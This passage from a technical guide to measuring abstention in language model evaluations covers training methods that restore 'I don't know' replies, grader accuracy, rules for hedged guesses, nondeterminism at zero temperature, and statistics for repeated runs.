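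The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. An evaluator should grade only the final reply, since that is what the user acts on. Including the reasoning would also lead the grader to count passing doubts as abstentions.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, but a further experiment supports it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive training stages of Tülu 3 and found that recall fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, which suggests that the reasoning models had kept some of their ability to abstain.

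### Restoring abstention with one training example

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tried to make that improvement permanent. They used three small Qwen3 reasoning models and a single problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not before it, so no one can calculate the cost.

The method trains a model to behave without an instruction as it already does with one:

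1. The model writes 32 replies to the payphone problem with no instruction about abstaining.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same replies, but its prompt also says to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't.
3. At each token, software compares the two models' probabilities for what comes next.
4. Training adjusts the first model to reduce the difference, and the process repeats ten times.

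If p(v) is the probability of token v without the instruction and q(v) is its probability with it, the difference is

D = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

In a made-up example with two possible tokens, the model without the instruction assigns a probability of 90% to continuing with a guess and 10% to abstaining, while the copy assigns 30% and 70%. Then D = 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7), which is about 0.79. If both assigned the same probabilities, D would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from that token.

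Li and Gu tested the models on 744 other problems, some with an answer and some without. "Larger training set" means training with the same method for one pass through 1,120 problems.

| Model and method | Right on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction in prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
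| Qwen3-4B, larger training set | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, one example | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction in prompt | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, larger training set | 91.5% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, one example | 89.1% | 85.9% | 2.6% |

The single example raised correct abstentions by 38 to 39 points and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by about 3 points. It worked less well on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which abstained on 64.1% of the unanswerable problems after training, compared with 69.6% when the instruction was in the prompt.

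Li and Gu's results change how we should read the 24% drop, because they show that reasoning models can notice a problem and still fail to abstain. Before training, when Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that information was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Training reduced that rate nearly tenfold without improving the model's ability to detect missing information. Adding a sentence to the prompt also corrects much of this failure.

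The study doesn't show that the drop has disappeared. Li and Gu didn't compare their models with versions that lacked reasoning training, and they tested three parts of AbstentionBench, not all 20 datasets. Their test problems mostly lack a necessary detail, so the training may not help a model that has never learned Racim's birthday. They also counted a reply as correct only if the model finished its reasoning unaided. Since the trained models reasoned about half as long on unanswerable problems, part of the gain may come from finishing more often.

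The gain also depends on the example. Li and Gu ranked 599 unanswerable problems by the initial value of D and trained a separate model on each of six. Overall accuracy ranged from 66.7%, no better than the original model, to 83.9%. The payphone problem ranked 541st but gave the best result, 86.6%, so someone repeating the method with another example should expect a smaller gain. Adding the missing price to the payphone problem removed the benefit.

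### What to record when temperature is unavailable

The evaluator should write "not adjustable" beside temperature instead of assuming a value, and record the settings below.

**Model version and service.** Some developers offer dated versions that don't change, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only an undated name. The service matters because one can reject a temperature setting that another ignores, even for the same model. If the service can pass declined requests to a second model, as Anthropic's can, the evaluator should turn that off or record which model replied.

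Default effort levels can differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the default as high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a test that leaves effort unset would compare the two at different levels. Prompt wording can also affect whether a model reasons. Anthropic found that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning but didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

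**Token limit and tokens used.** On Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning counts towards the token limit, so a low limit can end a reply before any answer appears. Such an empty reply is not an abstention. The number of reasoning tokens is also worth recording, because how much the model reasons varies from question to question, even at the same effort level.

The date of a test matters because the model behind a name can change. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", which points to the newest model in ChatGPT, so tests under that name before and after the change aren't comparable.

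If a model's temperature is fixed, evaluators can vary its reasoning effort instead, running the same procedure at the lowest level, the level used in practice and the highest. The test should include both answerable and unanswerable questions, since more reasoning can help on one kind and hurt on the other.

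## Recognising "don't know" in the output

A measured abstention rate depends on how the evaluator recognises abstentions. A program can check for an exact phrase that the prompt requires or search for any phrase on a list of typical ones. Another language model can also grade each reply. Each method can mislabel replies, as these examples about Mohammed Racim show.

| Method | Reply | Likely label | Better label |
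|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase, "I abstain" | "I have no record of his date of birth." | Wrong | Abstention |
| Phrase search in the first sentence | "Racim was an Algerian painter. I don't know when he was born." | Wrong | Abstention |
| Phrase search in the first sentence | "I'm not sure, but I think it was June 24, 1896." | Abstention | Right |
| Model as grader | "He didn't." (asked when Racim won a Nobel Prize) | Wrong | Abstention |

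### Three ways to label a reply

Searching for an exact phrase works well if the model uses that phrase. When Moon instructed the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", a phrase search and a model grader disagreed about abstention on 0.4% of replies, compared with 9.3% without that instruction. The instruction also made abstention far more common, as described earlier, so requiring a phrase makes labelling easier but changes the behaviour being tested. This method suits applications whose prompt already prescribes a phrase.

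A phrase search takes little compute and always gives the same reply the same label. Moon's version checks the first sentence for ten phrases, including "I do not know", "not sure", "cannot answer" and "unknown". No list covers every wording, and some phrases can also appear in real answers. For example, "Unknown" is the right answer to a question about the title of a 2011 thriller starring Liam Neeson.

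A model grader reads the question, the answer key and the reply, so it can recognise abstentions in wordings that nobody listed in advance. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the grader missed some replies that rejected a false premise with a bare negation, and it labelled some direct answers as abstentions. Its labels matched human labels on 89% of 200 replies. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the total, with the grader counting 44% of replies as abstentions and people counting 46%. The total can therefore be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong.

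The grader should also see only the final reply because the steps behind it can sway the score. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, identical answers received different scores when only the record of the system's steps differed. AbstentionBench has a related weakness. Its grading prompt includes whether the model should have abstained, which could bias the grader towards finding that the model did what it should have.

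### How accurate the graders are

Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, used half of them to refine AbstentionBench's grader and tested it on the other half. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the human labels 88% of the time. Two larger models had almost the same accuracy but made different errors. In the table, precision is the share of reported abstentions that were real, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the grader found. The last column is recall divided by precision.

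| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported abstentions per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | 80 |

On these replies, switching the grader from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o would lower the reported abstention rate by about a sixth, even though the tested model stays the same. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 150 replies.

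Moon also labelled 300 replies, without knowing which model or grader each label would be compared with. A Claude model labelled them independently, and Moon settled the eight disagreements. The main model grader, Qwen3-30B, matched the final labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, and the phrase-based grader matched them on 83.8%. On the other 60 replies, chosen because the two graders disagreed, the model grader matched the final labels on 86.7% and the phrase-based grader on 10%. Some of the phrase-based grader's errors were in telling right answers from wrong ones, which it did by looking for the exact wording of the answer key.

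Accuracy can fall on other kinds of replies. In a later audit of 100 replies from Moon's training experiments, half of them chosen as hard cases, the model grader matched the final labels on 89% and the phrase search matched them on 52%.

The next table shows how many replies each method counted as abstentions when the prompt stated a 75% threshold without the "I abstain" line.

| Model | Model grader | Phrase search |
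|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 70% | 62% |
| SmolLM3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 0.3% |
| RL-Zero General | 20% | 1% |

By the phrase search alone, four of these five models almost never abstained. The count for RL-Zero General, a reasoning model from the OLMo 3 family, is the most doubtful. The model never marked the end of its reasoning, so the graders received its whole output. The phrase search checked only the first sentence, while the model grader may have counted passing doubts in the reasoning as abstentions. Moon did not determine which count was more accurate.

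These differences also affect scores. At an error penalty of 3, Moon scored OLMo 3 at −23 points per 100 questions when the model grader identified abstentions and −54 when the phrase search did. The choice of method accounted for 27 points of the 31-point difference. For 143 of 1,000 replies, the model grader recorded an abstention and the phrase search recorded an attempt. When told to guess, OLMo 3 got 18% of those questions right, so counting the replies as attempts lowered its score.

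Other audits suggest that automatic graders tend to report too many abstentions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, the grader disagreed with the human majority on four of 200 replies, and all four were false alarms. The detector in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which combined keywords with a model, reported 43 abstentions in 100 replies, while people counted 33. Most of its false alarms occurred because it gave too much weight to hedging, including in replies that ended with a definite answer.

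*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in 10 of 16 disagreements. The paper argues that this bias is acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model. But the human check covered only replies from GPT-4o-mini, so it can't show whether the bias is equal across models.

### Rules for hard cases

Written rules with examples make labels more consistent. The rules below suit a test of short factual answers. "Broken" is a separate label for replies that contain neither a usable answer nor an abstention.

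| Case | Sample reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged guess | "Probably 1912." | Attempt (wrong) |
| Answer with a disclaimer | "June 24, 1896, but please check this." | Attempt (right) |
| Several candidates, no choice | "Either June 24, 1896 or March 3, 1901." | Abstention |
| Several candidates, one chosen | "Some say 1901, but it was June 24, 1896." | Attempt (right) |
| Challenge to a false premise | "Racim never won a Nobel Prize." | Abstention |
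| Challenge to a true premise | "There was no Algerian artist called Racim." | Attempt (wrong) |
| Empty or cut-off reply | "Mohammed Racim, the Algerian painter, was" | Broken |
| Gibberish | "June velvet the the harbour 18 of nine" | Broken |

**Hedged guesses.** Wei and colleagues grade a hedged guess like any other answer, but AbstentionBench's grader can count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention. Wei and colleagues' rule is better for factual questions because the user still receives a specific claim. Hedges are also weak warnings. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. At a 64% error rate, hedged guesses raise the score only if the error penalty is below 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. At higher penalties they lower the score, and counting them as abstentions would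 hide that loss.

**Disclaimers.** An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer. Haas and colleagues' grading prompt gives full credit to a reply that names Barack Obama's daughters and adds "I'm not sure and would have to double check". Replies are harder to classify when a document lacks the requested figure. *MARO* describes replies that note the gap and then give a figure from another year, which can mislead a reader as much as a confident error. If the reply offers that figure as the answer, the evaluator should count it as a fabrication. If it clearly presents the figure as background, "partial abstention" is a fairer label.

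Haas and colleagues count a list of candidates as "not attempted" unless the reply settles on one. Otherwise a model could earn credit by listing every plausible date. Vague answers need a rule too. Under the grading prompt in *Cortex*, incomplete answers are wrong and answers that are too vague are "not attempted", so a partial date such as "June 1896" could receive either label. An example in the prompt would show which label to use.

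**Challenges to the premise.** Kirichenko and colleagues count a challenge to a false premise as an abstention, even if the reply goes on to answer a corrected question. If the premise is true, the challenge is a factual error. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of factual knowledge, found that its grader too often marked false refusals, irrelevant answers and degenerate text as "not attempted" when they should have counted as wrong. On one model's outputs, adding an example of each to the grading prompt raised agreement with human experts on this distinction from 75.3% to 97.6%. If the scoring penalises errors, an evaluator shouldn't also count a plain "I don't know" as wrong, because abstaining would then be penalised as much as a wrong answer.

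**Empty and cut-off replies.** A cut-off reply that already contains a complete answer can be graded normally. For the rest, Moon calculated the score twice, first counting every cut-off reply as an abstention and then counting every one as an error. About 11% of OLMo 3's replies hit the token limit, and at a penalty of 3 it scored −14 when these counted as abstentions and −48 when they counted as errors. OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, left 17% of its replies unfinished and scored −43 and −94.

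Some grading rules count technical failures as "don't know" answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) labels empty replies "not attempted". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the same label to any reply that its grader fails to grade, even though the tested model may have answered correctly. Running the grader again and sending repeated failures to a person is better. Cheng and colleagues let the grader reply "unknown" if it can't tell whether a reply matches the answer key.

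**Gibberish.** *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses a separate detector for incoherent text because model graders label such text unreliably. The detector looks for very improbable word sequences, heavy repetition and a low share of dictionary words. With Llama 3.1's default top-p setting, the detector flagged 70.5% of replies at T = 1.5 and almost all at T = 2.

### Scoring hedged guesses in two ways

Suppose a model gives these replies to ten questions that all have answers. The sample wording is for the question about Racim.

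| Reply | Sample wording | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | "June 24, 1896" | 4 |
| Plain and wrong | "March 3, 1901" | 1 |
| Hedged and right | "Probably June 24, 1896" | 1 |
| Hedged and wrong | "Probably 1912" | 2 |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 2 |

The replies stay the same, but the measures depend on how the evaluator labels the three hedged guesses.

| Measure | Hedged guesses as attempts | Hedged guesses as abstentions |
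|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 5 |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Plain accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on attempts | 62.5% | 80% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 17% |
| Total score at L = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total score at L = 3 | −4 | 1 |

At a penalty of 3, the model scores worse than always abstaining if hedged guesses count as answers, and better if they count as abstentions. Plain accuracy is higher under the first rule, because the hedged guess that was right counts as correct.

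A grader must not mix the two rules by counting hedged guesses as answers when they are right and as abstentions when they are wrong. Mixing them would give five right, one wrong and four abstentions, for a score of 2 at L = 3, and would reward a model for hedging every answer. If hedged guesses are common, the evaluator should count them separately so that readers can apply either rule.

### How temperature can bias the labels

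*Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that Qwen2.5-7B worded its safety refusals differently at higher temperatures. If the wording of "don't know" replies changed in a similar way, a phrase search would miscount them.

Among the replies that a panel of three model graders classed as refusals, the share with a standard opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell from 75.8% at T = 1 to 51.1% at T = 2. Greedy decoding favours the most common opening, while sampling at a high temperature makes other wordings more likely. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of all replies that each method would count as refusals.

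| Method | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard openings only | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Standard openings and a longer list of phrases | 89.1% | 84.7% | 74.0% |
| Majority of three model graders | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.5% |

The longer list of phrases reduced the bias, but it still showed a fall of 15 points, compared with 3 for the panel, because the share of refusals that used none of the listed phrases nearly tripled.

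The size of this bias follows from the grader's two error rates. Let a be the true abstention rate, s the share of abstentions that the grader recognises, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as abstentions. The measured rate is

m = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a model abstains on 30% of questions at both temperatures, and a phrase search has no false positives. If s, the share of abstentions the search detects, fell from 75.8% to 51.1%, as it did for the standard refusals, the measured abstention rate would fall from 22.7% to 15.3%.

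A higher temperature can also raise the measured abstention rate if the grader counts gibberish as "don't know". A grader tested at T = 0 may therefore be less accurate at T = 1 or T = 2.

### Checking the labels

People should check a sample from every temperature and prompt condition, because the grader's error rates can differ between them:

1. Draw at least 50 replies at random from each combination of temperature and prompt. Don't use the grader's labels to choose them.
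2. Remove the model's name, the temperature and the grader's label, then shuffle the replies from all conditions together.
3. Have two people label each reply independently, using the written rules. Record how often they agree before they discuss the differences and settle on a final label.
4. For each condition, compare the final labels with the grader's. Report the number of missed abstentions and false alarms, with an example of each.
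5. If the errors lead to a change in the grading prompt, test the new version on fresh replies.

Fifty replies per condition can reveal only large problems. If the grader matches 45 of 50 labels, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 matches out of 200, it runs from 85% to 93%. The estimate of s is even less certain because it depends only on the abstentions in the sample, which number about 15 out of 50 at an abstention rate of 30%.

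The sample also allows a rough correction. Rearranging the formula gives

a = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader marks 20% of answers as abstentions at T = 1, and in the human-labelled sample it detects 60% of abstentions (s = 0.60) with a false-alarm rate of 5% (f = 0.05). The corrected abstention rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. The evaluator should publish both the raw and corrected rates, since the corrected rate is subject to the uncertainty in s and f.

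Evaluators can find hard cases quickly by also sampling replies on which two automatic graders disagree. They should report this sample separately, as Moon did, because it contains far more errors than a typical set of replies.

The grader's settings should stay the same in every condition, because changing them could create a difference that has nothing to do with the tested model. Either greedy decoding or sampling can work. Kirichenko and colleagues found greedy decoding crucial to their grader's accuracy, while Cheng and colleagues sampled three grades for each reply and averaged them.

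## Repeating questions and combining mixed answers

A model with a 30% abstention rate may decline the same 30% of questions every time, or it may decline every question 30% of the time. One run per question can't distinguish the two, because both give about 30 abstentions per 100 questions. Asking a declined question again gains the user nothing in the first case but will probably produce an answer in the second.

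### What repeated runs reveal

The table shows what an evaluator would see after asking 100 questions five times each. In the mixed case, the model always declines 20 questions, declines another 20 half the time, and never declines the other 60. The average abstention rate is 30% in every row.

| Abstentions in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30 questions every time | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
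| Every question 30% of the time | 16.8 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 60.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 20.6 |

The *flip rate* is the chance that two runs of the same question disagree about whether to abstain. If a of K runs abstain on a question, the share of pairs that disagree is

f = 2a(K − a) / (K(K − 1))

With two abstentions in five runs, f is 12/20, or 60%. The expected flip rate, averaged over all questions, is 0% in the first row, 42% in the second and 10% in the third.

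Some studies instead report the share of questions with any disagreement, which rises with the number of runs. In the second row, that share would be 42% after two runs and 83% after five. The flip rate doesn't rise with the number of runs, so it can be compared between studies that used different numbers of runs.

The flip rate doesn't include changes between right and wrong answers, so the evaluator has to count those separately. This is easiest with multiple-choice questions like those in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), where each answer is a single letter. With open questions, the evaluator first has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

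Another common measure is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For abstention decisions, it is roughly 1 − f/(2r(1 − r)), where r is the abstention rate. The three rows have alphas of 1, 0 and 0.76.

Models can differ in consistency even at the same temperature. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models survey questions ten times each at T = 0.2. Alpha was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on both reported measures, but only 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. The models were simulating people's survey answers, so these figures don't measure abstention.

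Moon's test of OLMo 3 at T = 1, described earlier, falls between the extremes. The model made the same decision in all five samples on 45% of the questions. If every question had the same 66.2% chance of abstention, that figure would have been about 13%.

### Whether abstention attaches to particular questions

Ling and colleagues tested this by re-asking the true-or-false problems on which their models had wrongly chosen "Unknown", three times each, with "Unknown" still an option. The models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of these problems, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did so on 70.6%.

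For comparison, Ling and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if a model were equally likely to abstain on every problem in a set. At an abstention rate of 42.4%, for example, the chance of three abstentions in a row is 0.424³, or 7.6%. The average chance over the six combinations of model and problem set is 8.2%.

That average gives each combination equal weight, but more of the repeated problems came from combinations with high abstention rates. Weighting each combination by its number of abstentions raises the expected figure to about 14%. This is still far below 66.1%, so the models were much more likely to abstain on some problems than on others.

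On about a third of the selected problems, at least one of the three new runs gave an answer, so the decision whether to abstain isn't fixed on every problem. It may not be fixed on any of them, because the 66.1% would also arise if every problem had an 87% chance of abstention in each run (0.87³ ≈ 0.66).

Ling and colleagues also repeated only the problems on which a model had already abstained. This selection favours problems with a high chance of abstention and leaves out those that a model answered the first time but might decline the next. The redraws therefore can't provide a flip rate for the whole test.

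The temperature of the redraws is also unclear. Ling and colleagues report using "the default temperature", which could mean each provider's default or the value of 0 that they used elsewhere. At T = 0, we would expect most replies to repeat, so it would be more surprising that a third of the problems got at least one different reply.

Consistent abstention isn't necessarily a mistake either, because a model that lacks a fact should decline the question every time.

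### Why replies can differ at T = 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but two identical requests at T = 0 can still get different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this mainly to changes in how many requests a server handles together.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but adding 0.1 to (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in groups called *batches*, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, this difference can change which one greedy decoding picks.

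The lab asked a version of Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The same thing could happen to an abstention. If "June" and "I" are almost equally likely as the first token of a reply about Mohammed Racim's date of birth, one request may return the date and the next may return "I don't know".

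In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which token ranks first. They compared a small Qwen model's top token when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the test without a batch caused no changes.

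Even rare changes can affect many long replies. Before Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to reduce these differences, 53.8% of its replies to grade-school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Many of these differences may affect only the wording, but an early change can also alter the reasoning and lead to a different answer.

A brief check can miss the problem. In one of their tests, batching had no effect on 512-token texts, but on 384-token texts it changed the gap between the top two scores in about 54% of cases at batch sizes of 8 and 16. The effect disappeared at a batch size of 32. An evaluator who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the model always gave the same output.

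Batch effects also matter above T = 0 because they change the probabilities from which the software samples. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models on the same prompts alongside different sets of other requests. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Questions that a model might either answer or abstain on are therefore the most susceptible to batch effects.

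These effects may explain part of the gap between Roig's two servers, on which Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63% at T = 0. Roig attributes the gap to noise between runs but didn't test whether batch size caused it. Each figure averages eight runs, which should have reduced independent noise. But if each server formed similar batches in every run, the same changes could have recurred each time, and averaging wouldn't have removed them.

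An evaluator who runs an open model can prevent batch effects. The *batch invariance* page for vLLM, a widely used software package, describes a setting that makes output independent of batch size and order. With a fixed random seed, the page's example gives repeatable output even at T = 0.7. Batch invariance slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test of its own version, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

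Users of a commercial service can't control how it batches requests, so they need repeated runs even at T = 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, uses T = 0 to reduce variation but doesn't claim that its runs are exactly reproducible. A fixed seed lets someone reproduce one sampled reply, but it doesn't show how often users would get a different one.

### Combining five replies

Suppose five runs of the question about Racim's date of birth give "I don't know" twice, the right date twice and a wrong date once. With an error penalty of 1, the score depends on how the evaluator combines the five answers. The last column gives the average score over many sets of five runs, assuming each reply has a 40% chance of being an abstention, a 40% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being the same wrong date. Ties count as abstentions.

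| Rule | Combined reply | Score for these five runs | Average over many sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the five scores | None | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Abstain unless three replies agree | I don't know | 0 | 0.26 |
| Take the commonest attempted answer | Right date | 1 | 0.44 |

The first rule measures how well a single reply serves a user on average. The five scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 and −1, so the average is 0.2. This is the right measure for an ordinary chatbot, which replies once to each question.

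The second rule measures a system that asks the model five times and answers only when at least three replies agree. No reply occurred three times here, so the system abstains. Over many sets of five runs, it would abstain 62% of the time, whereas the model alone abstains 40%.

The third rule ignores abstentions and measures how often the model's most common remaining answer is right. This helps show which questions the model can answer correctly, but gives little information about whether it abstains when it should. If four runs returned "I don't know" and one returned a wrong date, the system would still return the wrong date.

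The last two rules measure the model together with a voting procedure. A user who gets one reply doesn't get the benefit of the vote, and a company that wants that benefit has to pay for five replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the methods mainly by their effect on the expected score. Averaging more runs reduces noise without changing the expected score, while voting can change it.

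Voting can change the abstention rate too. Suppose the evaluator counts a question as declined if at least three of its five runs abstain. A model that always declines the same 30% of questions keeps its 30% rate, but a model that declines every question 30% of the time falls to a rate of 16%.

*Second Guess* (2026) asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" added as an option. If the two replies differ, the system returns "I don't know", even if the model chose a substantive answer both times. The abstention rate therefore describes the whole system rather than the model alone, as it does in the two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested.

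A vote can also come out differently when the runs are repeated. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* used the most common of ten replies for its main results, and notes that this reply could differ between repeated sets. To test a voting system, the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure, including all five calls, and score the final reply each time.

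### Standard errors for repeated runs

A *standard error* estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the measurement. Five replies to one question provide less information than one reply to each of five questions, because the model is more likely to abstain on some questions than on others. Treating all the replies as independent can therefore make the standard error too small, so the result looks more precise than it is.

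Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs for each question first. If s_i is the average for question i, s̄ is the average over all n questions, and the questions are independent, the standard error is

SE = √(Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

The same formula works for abstention rates, accuracy and penalty scores. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

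The next table applies it to the three cases from the start of this section, with 200 questions and five runs each. The values are expected standard errors in percentage points.

| | All 1,000 replies treated as independent | Runs averaged by question | For these 200 questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30% of questions every time | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Every question 30% of the time | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
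| Mixed | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The first column is correct only for the second row, where all the questions behave alike. In the first row, four of the five runs add no information, so the correct standard error is more than twice the value in the first column.

The last two columns serve different purposes. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions. If a model always declines the same 60 of 200 questions, its abstention rate on that set is exactly 30%, but the rate could differ on another 200 questions of the same kind. Most evaluators want to draw conclusions about other questions, so they should use the middle column.

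Some researchers run the whole test a few times and report the spread of the totals. Wang points out that this spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It is also a poor estimate of the noise between runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the question-level results.

The evaluator should also group related questions, such as those that concern the same document or paraphrase one another, when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large. This increase came from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question.

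### How many questions and runs to buy

Let B be the variance between questions in their long-run average score, and W the average variance between runs of the same question. Miller shows that

SE² = (B + W/K) / n

More questions reduce both parts of the error, while more runs reduce only the second. An evaluator can estimate W from a pilot by calculating the variance between runs for each question and averaging the results. Subtracting W/K from the variance of the question averages then gives an estimate of B.

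In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table shows standard errors for accuracy under that assumption.

| Questions | Runs per question | Total replies | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
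| 200 | 12 | 2,400 | 2.2 |

For a total of 1,200 replies, asking 1,200 questions once each gives the most precise average. If only 200 questions exist, six runs instead of one reduce the standard error from 3.5 to 2.4 points. Twelve runs reduce it only to 2.2, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.0.

New questions also cost money to write and check. If each question costs c_q and each graded reply costs c_r, the best number of runs for a fixed budget is

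K = √((c_q / c_r) × (W / B))

Suppose a question costs $5 and a reply costs 10 cents. With Miller's variances, K is √(50 × 2), or 10. A budget of $1,000 then buys 166 questions with ten runs each, for a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 points for 196 questions with one run each. If the questions are free, one run per question gives the most precise average, but the evaluator needs at least two to measure the flip rate.

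When comparing two prompts, temperatures or models on the same questions, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each question and apply the standard error formula to those differences. Miller calculates the smallest difference that a hypothetical comparison of two models on 198 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% false-positive rate. Raising the number of runs from one to ten lowers that difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

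Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. It changes how often the model abstains, and it can turn variation between runs (W) into variation between questions (B). In Miller's true-or-false example, greedy decoding reduces W from 1/6 to 0 but raises B from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run stays the same, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

Token probabilities can sometimes replace repeated runs. If a model gives the option "Unknown" a 30% probability, the evaluator can record an abstention rate of 0.3 instead of sampling one reply and recording 0 or 1. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that this gives the same average as repeated sampling, with less noise, if the sampling is done at T = 1 without top-k or top-p. In their experiment with simulated shoppers, it reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to 20.

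The saving may be much smaller for a model that reasons before answering, because the reasoning may already determine its choice and can differ between runs. The evaluator then still needs several runs.

### What to report

A reader should be able to rescore the results with another error penalty and see how stable they are. The table lists what to publish, with an invented example for a test of 200 answerable questions. Results for unanswerable questions belong in a separate table.

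| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1,000 replies: 520 right, 180 wrong, 290 abstentions, 10 broken |
| Prompt | Full text, including the offer of "I don't know" and any stated scoring rule |
| Model and settings | Exact version, service and test dates; T = 1, top-p = 1, no top-k, medium reasoning effort, limit of 4,000 tokens |
| Number of runs | Five per question, each in a new conversation |
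| Combining rule | Average of the five scores, with no voting |
| Score at L = 1 | 34 points per 100 questions if broken replies count as abstentions, or 33 if they count as errors |
| Standard error | 4.5 points, with runs averaged by question |
| Flip rate | 14% of pairs of runs disagreed about whether to abstain |
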